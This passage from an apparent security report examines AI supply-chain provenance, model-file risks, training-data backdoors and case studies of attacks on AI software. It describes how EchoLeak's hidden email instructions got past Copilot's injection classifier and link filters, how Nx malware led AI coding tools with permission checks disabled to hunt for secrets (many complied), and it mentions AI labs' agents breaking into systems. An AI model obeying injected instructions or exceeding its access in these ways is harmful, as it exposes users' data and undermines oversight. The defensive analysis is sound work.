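Least privilege cannot prevent harm that uses only the access a task requires. A supplier might deliver slightly less than the company ordered but bill for the full quantity. If the warehouse recorded a full delivery, the assistant's draft payment would satisfy every rule in the table above. Tighter permissions would not help unless they stopped the assistant from drafting payments altogether. The company needs a better delivery check, which it would also need if a person drafted the payments.

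An attacker may also try to change the records the rules depend on. If someone posing as a supplier persuades the clerk to update the account on file, the assistant will draft payments to the new account and the payment tool will accept them. With the limits in place, the attacker has to deceive the clerk instead of the model. This is safer for the company because clerks handle fewer account changes than invoices and can confirm each one by phone, but payment fraud is still possible.

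Hidden instructions can also do harm through the text an assistant writes. They might cause it to describe a disputed invoice as settled, or to recommend one supplier over another. Progent would not block this, because the assistant would call no forbidden tool. Shi and colleagues leave such attacks outside Progent's scope, and CaMeL's developers exclude them too. People who make decisions from an assistant's summaries therefore need access to the original documents, especially when a document's author would benefit from the decision.

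Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should be an attack that uses only the agent's permitted actions. This would be a harder test than trying to widen the rules, and more realistic for a company whose payment limits are already tight. An attacker who cannot add a new account may look for the most profitable payment the existing rules allow.

None of these limits helps if someone has tampered with the payment tool itself, so the company also needs to know where its tools came from and whether anyone has changed them.

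## Measurements of the AI supply chain, and what provenance can show

The accounts assistant relies on files that other people made. If the company runs an open-weight model, its weights probably came from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The payment tool contains open-source libraries and may itself come from a public registry. Several kinds of records can show where these files came from and whether anyone has changed them, but none shows that a file is safe.

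### From a file hash to a bill of materials

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If a developer publishes a model's hash, the company can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. A match proves that the copy is identical to the file behind the published hash, but it doesn't prove who published the hash. An attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the model and the hash.

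A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points out that this check works however the file was delivered, including through mirror sites and offline transfers, so the company does not have to trust the site it downloaded from. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, verifying an NVIDIA signature confirms that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has tampered with it. The signature would still be valid if NVIDIA had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. The company using the model also has to know which publisher to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious file with their own key.

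Anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign files with it until the owner notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids such keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate that identifies the account. After the publisher signs the file, Sigstore records the signature in a public log. *Sentry* (2025) describes how the method works for datasets as well as models. The log entry proves that someone in control of the account signed the file. Publishers can also search the log for signatures they did not make. But an attacker who has taken over the account gets a genuine certificate. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that the log does not record which registry distributed the file.

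A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was built. In SLSA, a widely used framework for such statements, it covers the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An attestation for the payment tool would link the installed program to a particular version of its source code, so a reviewer could read the right code. It would not show that anyone had read that code, and a program built from malicious source code can also have a genuine attestation.

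Bills of materials, including those for AI (AIBOMs), usually follow one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Governments issued two sets of minimum contents for them in 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner bodies and published in July, covers all software. Its new fields include a hash for each component and a signature from the SBOM's author. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published seven groups of additional elements for AI in May.

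| Group | What an AIBOM should record |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, signature, tool used, version and date |
| System | Components, producer, data flows, use of customers' data, intended application |
| Models | Name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training methods, limitations, licence, any earlier model it came from |
| Datasets | Name, content, hash, origin, sensitivity, licence |
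| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system, and a link to any hardware list |
| Security | Controls, certifications, security contacts, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

These elements are voluntary. The security group includes prompt-injection controls, so a buyer could use the list to ask a supplier which of these controls its product has. The working group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate field. A buyer of an agent should ask about autonomy separately, since it largely determines how much damage a compromised component could do.

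An AIBOM lists whatever its author entered. A valid signature proves who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the list may still be wrong or incomplete.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as they are loaded. Many developers save models with pickle, a format that comes with the Python programming language. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is in effect a small program, a series of instructions for rebuilding the model that run when the file is loaded. These instructions can call almost any Python function, so a malicious file can call one that runs system commands. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control.

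Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading software only reads numbers into memory. GGUF, a common format for running language models locally, also holds data without such instructions. Both formats protect the computer that loads the file, but neither prevents harm from the weights themselves, which can contain a backdoor.

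In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier study included old repositories and the later one did not, so the difference does not mean that the use of pickle fell by four-fifths. More likely, most new models avoid pickle while many older models that use it are still popular. Some of the newer pickle files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known publisher does not guarantee a safe format.

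Safe formats look much rarer across the whole of Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, reports that 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors. But few companies will encounter most of these models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that only about 3% of the 2.9 million models in a later snapshot had more than 100 downloads.

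A Hugging Face tool offers to convert developers' models to safetensors automatically. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were not accepting these offers. It also advises them to delete the old file after converting, because users may load it by accident. Many keep it, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that held both formats.

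A company can avoid the risk by requiring its software to load only safetensors or GGUF files. This takes almost no effort if the model it wants is available in one of these formats. If it isn't, the company can use a restricted loader, which limits the functions that a pickle file can call. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has had such a loader on by default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would block. Some other libraries turn the loader off so that their models will work.

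PickleBall, the researchers' loader, analyses a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and blocks all others. In their test it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. Like the payment rule in the previous section, it restricts what can happen without needing to detect an attack, and it also blocks some legitimate work.

### How accurate model-file scanners are

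Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows users the results. In the sample that Qin and colleagues studied, it had labelled 5,840 files safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious function for an ordinary purpose. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result, and these were also harmless.

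Malicious files therefore seem uncommon among popular new models, but the study does not give a rate, because nobody inspected the thousands of files labelled safe or needing caution. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

Qin and colleagues also compared four scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The error rates in the table cover only the files each scanner could read.

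| Scanner | Files it could read | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.2 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.2 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

ModelScan raised few false alarms but failed to read one file in five. It passed seven malicious files and, judging by its miss rate, failed to read about nine more. A company that blocked every file ModelScan couldn't read would have lost about 200 harmless ones in this test. Fickling flagged almost everything, so its alerts were nearly useless. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read but also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones.

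The three older scanners classify a file mainly by the functions it names. But harmless and malicious files may use the same function, so the name alone is often not enough to distinguish them. DITTO, designed by Qin and colleagues, follows the machine-learning library's loading process and simulates the file's instructions without running the dangerous ones. It then gives a language model a record of how the file would use each suspicious function, and the language model classifies the file as malicious or harmless.

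DITTO's performance depended heavily on the choice of language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, although these were demonstrations that would have done no real damage. An attacker could also put a prompt injection in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues describe one such attempt, which failed, but a single test by the scanner's own developers is weak evidence that it resists adaptive attacks. The developers also chose the test files and included the 21 that Hugging Face had already mislabelled, so an independent test might show a smaller gap between DITTO and PickleScan.

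### Signatures on models

Software for signing models is fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its tool in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) states that the tool works with models of any size and format, using either Sigstore or ordinary keys. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF also worked with Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, on a prototype that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

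These announcements show that models can be signed, but not how many are signed or how many companies check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a model goes into service is still a manual step. A signature doesn't protect a company that skips this step.

A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and configuration files that come with them, so someone could alter those files without invalidating the signature. OpenSSF's format can cover every file in a model's folder, so a company that checks the whole folder can detect such changes if the publisher signed all of it.

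Companies that run models on their own machines often use a quantised version, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. Usually someone other than the developer makes this version, so the developer's signature does not apply to the new file. The person who made it can sign it, but they may also have made other changes to the model. To rule this out, an outsider would have to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get an identical file.

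Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for the information this would require in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None of the 198 that contained suitable files recorded all of it, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used for the conversion. Small differences in that environment can change the result.

Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files in four repositories using only the details on the model pages. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore make many quantised models checkable with very little effort by recording a few more details.

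### Missing provenance as a warning sign

Attestations might help detect an attacker who steals a software developer's account. Such an attacker often uploads a malicious release by hand, so it lacks the build attestation that earlier releases had. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this rule on ordinary packages and known attacks. AI applications depend on many packages of this kind, though the packages tested were not AI models.

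About 43% of the packages sampled from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40% of those from PyPI, the main Python registry, had an attestation on at least one release. The samples covered packages with regular releases, so the share among all packages may be lower.

The rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. Fourteen of these failures came from a single security fix that its developers had published by hand. The rule also offered little protection. Only 17.5% of the npm packages in a census of attacks had earlier evidence to compare a malicious release with. The rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of them past it by using the access they already had to add evidence.

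Waiting a day before accepting new releases worked better. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with 41 malicious releases, and this delay would have kept out 36 of the 41. It helps because registries often remove malicious releases quickly. It also postpones urgent security fixes by a day, so a company would need a way to make exceptions.

### Registries of agent tools and skills

Agents have their own registries. Many of the tools agents use come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Agents can also load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. For example, a company might give its accounts assistant a skill for reading a certain type of invoice.

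*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. The true share may be higher, since the search may have missed some. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) scanned ClawHub, a public registry, and the 100 most-used skills on another site. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counting copies separately, but did not have time to review everything their software had flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. These totals do not show a trend, because the researchers searched different collections and counted in different ways.

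Two accounts had published 569 of the 703 skills (81%), so a registry that removed both accounts quickly would have eliminated most of the malicious skills in the collection. In 86.3% of cases, the skill offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. An agent in a sandbox with the network off by default could not download the prerequisite, but a user still might. *MalSkillBench* cautions that the collection reflects a few large campaigns, not the full range of possible attacks. A subtle skill published by only one person would be harder to find.

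Studies of MCP registries show more clearly what tools can do than how many are malicious. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites research by Stein, who monitored 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026. During that time, the share of tools that can change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65%. A malicious or faulty tool can therefore do more damage than before.

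*Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a study by Li and Gao that sorted 67,057 registry entries into safety categories by matching patterns in the text. This method is fast, but it cannot show what a server does when an agent calls it. A server can also change what a tool does after the user has approved it. If a company runs a tool on its own machines, it can record the hash of the approved file and refuse any changed version. If the tool runs on a supplier's server, the company has no file to check, so limits on the agent's permissions matter more.

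### Poisoned training data

Every record described so far can be genuine even if an attacker has corrupted the model. Developers train language models on text from the web, where an attacker could post documents designed to plant a backdoor. A developer who unknowingly collected them would train the backdoor into the model and then sign the result. The hash would match, the attestation would correctly describe the training, and the AIBOM would name the real dataset.

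In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach an agent to redirect payments, or that the same number would work on much larger models.

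A few hundred poisoned documents are very hard to find by inspecting a large dataset. If 250 documents in a billion were poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.25% chance of including any of them. A developer can search for known attacks, but needs some idea of what to look for.

Testing the finished model is no easier, because a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Examining the model's weights might narrow the search. If the company misses a backdoor, it can't count on fine-tuning to remove it.

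Comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted original can reveal some, but not all, later tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate deliberate changes in a quantised model from the small differences that ordinary software settings cause. Changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected if they were spread evenly, and a carefully targeted change also escaped detection. They therefore recommend reproducing the file exactly instead of relying on statistics. However, if the original was already poisoned, a faithful conversion will carry the poisoning over.

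Provenance helps mainly after someone has discovered the poisoning. Until then, the company has to rely on limits outside the model, such as the payment tool's check of account numbers.

### Whether bills of materials speed up a response

The main argument for bills of materials is that they help companies find software with known flaws. When researchers announce a flaw in a software library, every company that uses the library has to find out which of its applications contain the affected version. CISA argues that companies use too much software to do this by hand, and that they can match machine-readable lists against security advisories automatically.

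If a company has 200 applications and an employee needs half an hour to check each one, the work takes 100 hours. Searching 200 complete and current lists might take a few minutes, but this speeds up only the search. If the supplier needs three weeks to release a fix, the company remains exposed for those weeks unless it disables the affected applications, which the faster search lets it do sooner.

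The objection to bills of materials is that many buyers never use the ones they receive. CISA says that a growing number of organisations produce, share and analyse them, and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to prepare them. The law should increase the supply, but a manufacturer can comply even if no customer searches the list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AI bill of materials is not sufficient on its own and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

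Use of related records gives only indirect evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on pnpm's check of release evidence, so some developers use provenance when software makes it automatic. But there is no total to compare that number with, and the check does not involve bills of materials. Better evidence would come from comparing how long companies with and without bills of materials took to find the same flawed component. The G7 document offers no such comparison, so its case rests on plausible reasoning and expert agreement.

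A list also has to contain the information a buyer is looking for. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models. The tool filled in what it could from the models' public pages and scored each list's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. These scores are generous because every list received 20 points for fields that don't describe the model, such as the list's format and serial number. The table gives the share of lists that contained each of several other CycloneDX fields.

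| Information | Share of AIBOMs |
|---|---|
| Model name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Some of these gaps may come from the tool. A model's documentation page, or model card, is meant to describe its intended use, so a result of zero across nearly 98,000 models suggests that the tool missed this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results. They also found that almost every list had a description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were only placeholder text. A buyer who only checks that the field is filled in would miss this.

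Better-known models tend to have better documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the model cards of the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than those of the bottom 1,000. Erfan and colleagues found that 49% of the lists that named both a paper and a dataset also recorded technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that named neither. A company choosing between two equally suitable models can pick the one with better documentation.

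These lists are more useful for tracing flawed models than poisoned datasets. Every list includes the model's name and version, so if researchers announce a problem with a particular model, a company with AIBOMs for its applications can quickly find the ones that use it. But about three in five lists name no dataset, so failing to find a poisoned dataset in them would not show that the company's models are unaffected.

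A small company with one AI assistant for its accounts can get much of the benefit from a short record of each component's name, version, supplier and hash, as long as someone keeps it up to date. A large company needs machine-readable lists and software to search them. A company that uses a hosted assistant can't compile the list itself, so it has to ask the supplier for one and for a promise to report any change of model.

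## Case reports of attacks on companies' AI software

Unlike registry studies, which count malicious files, case reports can trace those files into companies. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 are well enough documented to compare. In one, EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated a flaw and the supplier fixed it, with no known victims. In the other five, attackers stole data from companies or distributed malicious software to users.

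A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not that criminals use it. Demonstrations are common. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

### A demonstrated flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, just by sending an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) that instructions in the email could make Copilot send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

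The attack got past three defences. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier did not flag the email, and a filter that removes links from Copilot's replies missed the attacker's link. The link pointed to an image, which the software displaying the reply fetched automatically, sending the stolen data in the request. A third defence allowed such requests only to approved addresses, but the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

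Rankiteo's *Aim Security* reports that Copilot had access to Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, but no company is known to have lost any of this data. The security firm Aim Labs discovered the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers did not have to do anything to get the fix and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

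The supplier of a hosted assistant can fix it for every customer at once, but customers depend on the supplier to do so. In this case, the fix took about four months, during which customers did not know about the flaw.

EchoLeak also used image loading to get data out, a route that is easy to overlook. An accounts assistant with no tool for sending email can still leak data if the program that displays its replies loads images from outside addresses. Limiting the assistant's tools does not prevent this, so the company has to block those images in the display program.

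### Stolen access tokens from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. These connections use OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service access another without the user's password. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from companies' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

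The tokens gave the attackers direct access to the records, so they did not need to deceive a language model. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), they took support cases, account details, user records and sales opportunities. They mainly wanted more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services, which customers sometimes paste into support requests. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

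The attackers had also stolen refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Short-lived access tokens give little protection if the thief has a refresh token.

Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August, 11 days after the earliest known theft, and revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. The attackers had deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* notes that logs survived for investigators to examine.

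Salesforce disabled its integrations with Salesloft, and Çelebi (2025) reports that Drift was also removed from AppExchange, Salesforce's app store. Google advised customers to review every service connected to Drift, replace the credentials and look for signs of unauthorised access.

### Malicious releases of Nx

In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Nx is not an AI product, but these versions used AI coding tools already installed on developers' computers. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* attributes the break-in to a flaw in an automated workflow on GitHub, which the attackers used to steal a publishing token. They then published the malicious versions on npm without changing the source code on GitHub. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, reports that these versions were available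 for just over five hours.

The coding tools, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, could read files on the developer's computer. The malware started them with permission checks switched off and told them to search for sensitive data. *s1ngularity*, by kfchou, reports that some refused but many complied. The refusals came from safeguards trained into the models or set by the vendors, and the mixed result supports the NCSC's advice not to rely on such safeguards alone.

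Datadog Security Labs reports that more than 2,000 different passwords, keys and other secrets leaked in the first phase. The malware posted them in similarly named public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. This made the theft unusually easy to detect but also let anyone copy the secrets. Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

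Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the Nx team revoked all publishing tokens, required two-factor login and adopted npm's trusted publishing, which accepts releases from an approved build process instead of from anyone with a long-lived token. The team also began requiring approval before outside contributors' workflows could run. It found that its own editor extension had been installing the malicious versions automatically, and released a new version of the extension without that feature.

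### A malicious email tool

Postmark, a service for sending email from applications, maintains an MCP server that lets AI assistants use the service. An outside developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name. According to the security company Koi, the copy worked properly for 15 versions. The next version, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer.

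The server handled everything the assistant sent. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* lists password reset links, invoices, internal messages and customer data among the exposed material.

Estimates of how many emails leaked are rough. Koi suggested that between 3,000 and 15,000 may have leaked, based on weekly downloads, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails*. ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package's removal, which is consistent with 1,500 a week only if most of the downloads came in about a week. Some downloads may also have been of earlier, harmless versions, or made by automated systems that never sent an email.

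Koi's software flagged the package as suspicious. Koi contacted the developer, who then deleted it from npm, but copies that companies had already installed kept forwarding emails. The real Postmark said it had no connection with the package, according to Paubox.

A company could easily miss such a tool. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's Idan Dardikman says that MCP servers "don't appear in any asset inventory" and skip the usual checks on suppliers. Koi sells security software, so it benefits from this argument, but with a register of approved tools, someone would at least have had to ask who had published this one.

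### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a software library that connects applications to language models from different suppliers. Attackers reached it through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Five days later, the attackers used LiteLLM's stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions of the library on PyPI.

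The malicious code had the same access as any other program the user ran. NSCC's *Security Alert*, a notice from Singapore's national supercomputing centre, warned that the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, login keys and environment variables, which are settings where developers often store passwords. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports, citing research by the security firm Wiz, that the group behind the campaign used stolen credentials within hours and then explored victims' cloud systems.

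The number of victims is uncertain. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours and that LiteLLM gets about 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, there would be about 425,000 downloads in three hours, but many would have been of older versions, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. NSCC told its users that the exposure window was more than five hours.

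The malware was discovered because the attackers made a mistake. Integrity360 reports that the second version kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers found the malware about 70 minutes after the first malicious release. Without that mistake, it might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

PyPI removed both versions, and the developers stopped publishing new ones while they reviewed their release process. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, were unaffected. The image used fixed versions of its components and did not download the malicious releases, according to the developers' statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

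### A tampered Claude Code extension

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and developers can use it inside code editors through an extension. On 29 October 2026, a malicious version of the extension appeared in the marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor company. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the malicious version was available for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) does not explain how the attacker got it into the marketplace.

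An editor extension can usually do anything the user can do without administrator rights. This one sent the attacker information about the computer, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. It also tried to set up a hidden remote login, which on most Windows and Mac computers required administrator rights it did not have. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at no more than 5,000.

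The security firm Phorion found the malicious package. Cursor removed it, closed the marketplace while it checked for other tampered extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. Phorion warned that uninstalling the extension would not remove the backdoor. Cursor advised affected users to isolate their machines and replace any credentials the machines could access.

Phorion said it found the package on Open VSX, a marketplace that several other editors use. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that the version there was compromised. Cursor's count covers only its own users.

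### Which practices would have helped

The table is written from the perspective of a company using the software, not its supplier. Every entry is a judgement, because nobody has repeated these attacks with different controls in place. For EchoLeak, "scanning" means checking text for prompt injection; for the last four cases, it means checking software for malicious code.

| Case | Provenance checks | Scanning | Narrower permissions | Monitoring |
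|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | No difference: Copilot was genuine | No difference: the email passed Microsoft's classifier | Reduced: Copilot could leak only what it could read | Little difference: data left through an approved Microsoft service |
| Salesloft Drift | No difference: Drift was genuine | No difference: the attackers used valid tokens | Reduced: narrower tokens would have exposed fewer records | Reduced: an alert on large exports could have shortened the theft |
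| Nx | Possibly prevented: the releases matched no change in the public source code | Uncertain: a scanner might not have recognised new malware in time | Reduced: a sandbox without credentials had less to steal | Reduced: a quick response could have made stolen tokens useless before the second wave |
| Postmark copy | Prevented: Postmark had not published the package | Possibly prevented: Koi's software did flag it | Little difference: sending email was the tool's purpose | Reduced: the same unknown address received every email |
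| LiteLLM | Prevented by fixed versions; no difference from checking the publisher's account | Uncertain: the code was disguised | Prevented or reduced: a network allowlist could have blocked the upload | Reduced: faster detection left less time to use stolen credentials |
| Claude Code extension | Prevented by comparison with Anthropic's own copy; no difference from checking the publisher's name | Uncertain: a scanner might have noticed the added code | Reduced: on most machines, remote login failed without administrator rights | Reduced: an alert on a new login key could have exposed the backdoor |

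The entries in the provenance column depend heavily on what the company checks. The compromised versions of Nx and LiteLLM reached users as official releases, published with the projects' own credentials. Anthropic had not made the tampered extension, but it appeared under Anthropic's name in what Sharma calls the official listing in Cursor's marketplace. He points out that checking the publisher's name does not help when the publisher is real. To detect the tampering, a company had to compare the file with something the attacker had not changed, such as the source code, an earlier approved version or Anthropic's own copy.

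Waiting a day before installing updates would have avoided the malicious versions of Nx, LiteLLM and the extension, since all three were gone within about 11 hours. Santos-Grueiro likewise found that a one-day delay kept out most of the malicious releases he studied. But waiting works only if somebody else discovers the problem first. If FutureSearch had also waited a day, LiteLLM's malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

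A network allowlist would have helped less than the NCSC's advice might suggest. The Nx malware sent stolen data to GitHub, which most software developers need to access. The copied email server sent its hidden copies through Postmark itself, and EchoLeak used a Microsoft service. Companies would probably have allowed all three services. The LiteLLM malware and the tampered extension contacted the attackers' own servers, so an allowlist could have stopped them.

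Rules on an agent's tool calls would not have stopped the copied email server either. The assistant asked the server to send a message to the correct person, so the request would have passed any check. The server then added the second recipient. A company could catch this by checking mail after it leaves the server, or prevent it by having the email service limit the recipients.

Narrower permissions would probably have reduced the harm in at least four of the five attacks with victims. These attacks are better support for least privilege than the invented scenarios in the May guidance, although there are only a few of them. Narrower permissions would rarely have prevented an attack altogether, because the software needed some access to do its job. Drift, for example, needed to read sales records, but perhaps not every support case. Customers could also have kept passwords out of support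 cases, leaving less for a thief to use elsewhere.

The LiteLLM attack complicates the case for scanning because the attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers were using. Security tools can also be compromised, and they often have unusually broad access. LiteLLM's users might have been protected if the developers had run the scanner where it could not reach the publishing credentials, but the users had no control over this.

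### What case reports leave out

None of the five attacks with victims began with prompt injection, but these cases are not a random sample and don't show that companies can ignore it. Attacks on widely used software attract attention because they affect thousands of people at once. If a hidden instruction in an email makes one company's assistant pay a criminal, the company may never publish the case. It may even record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, without realising that the instruction existed.

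Attackers' mistakes also affect which cases become known. The LiteLLM malware crashed a computer, and the Nx malware published its stolen data. Without these mistakes, either might have run unnoticed for months. A lack of reported victims does not prove that nobody used a flaw, although it is reassuring when the supplier has looked for signs of misuse.

Successful defences are even less visible. EchoLeak shows that one carefully designed email got past Microsoft's classifier, but not how many malicious emails the classifier stopped. If it blocked 999 attacks out of 1,000, researchers would still write about the one that got through. Collections of case reports therefore make defences look worse than they are, but they also understate the danger because some incidents go unreported. The reports don't show which effect is larger.

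The published numbers usually count people or companies that might have been affected. Google's count of 700 organisations covers those "potentially" affected, the figure of 5,000 Cursor users is a maximum, and download counts can include software that was never installed. The number of secrets leaked through Nx comes closer to measuring actual loss, but many of them may have been useless to an attacker. The figures also exclude the 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' own agents broke into systems without an outside attacker.

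Security companies found or investigated most of these attacks, so the earlier caution about vendors' advice applies here too. Their technical findings are more reliable when the supplier confirms them, as Cursor did.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Researchers have tried to fill part of this gap by searching the web for unreported prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and found about 15,300 injections, or about one for every 78,000 addresses.

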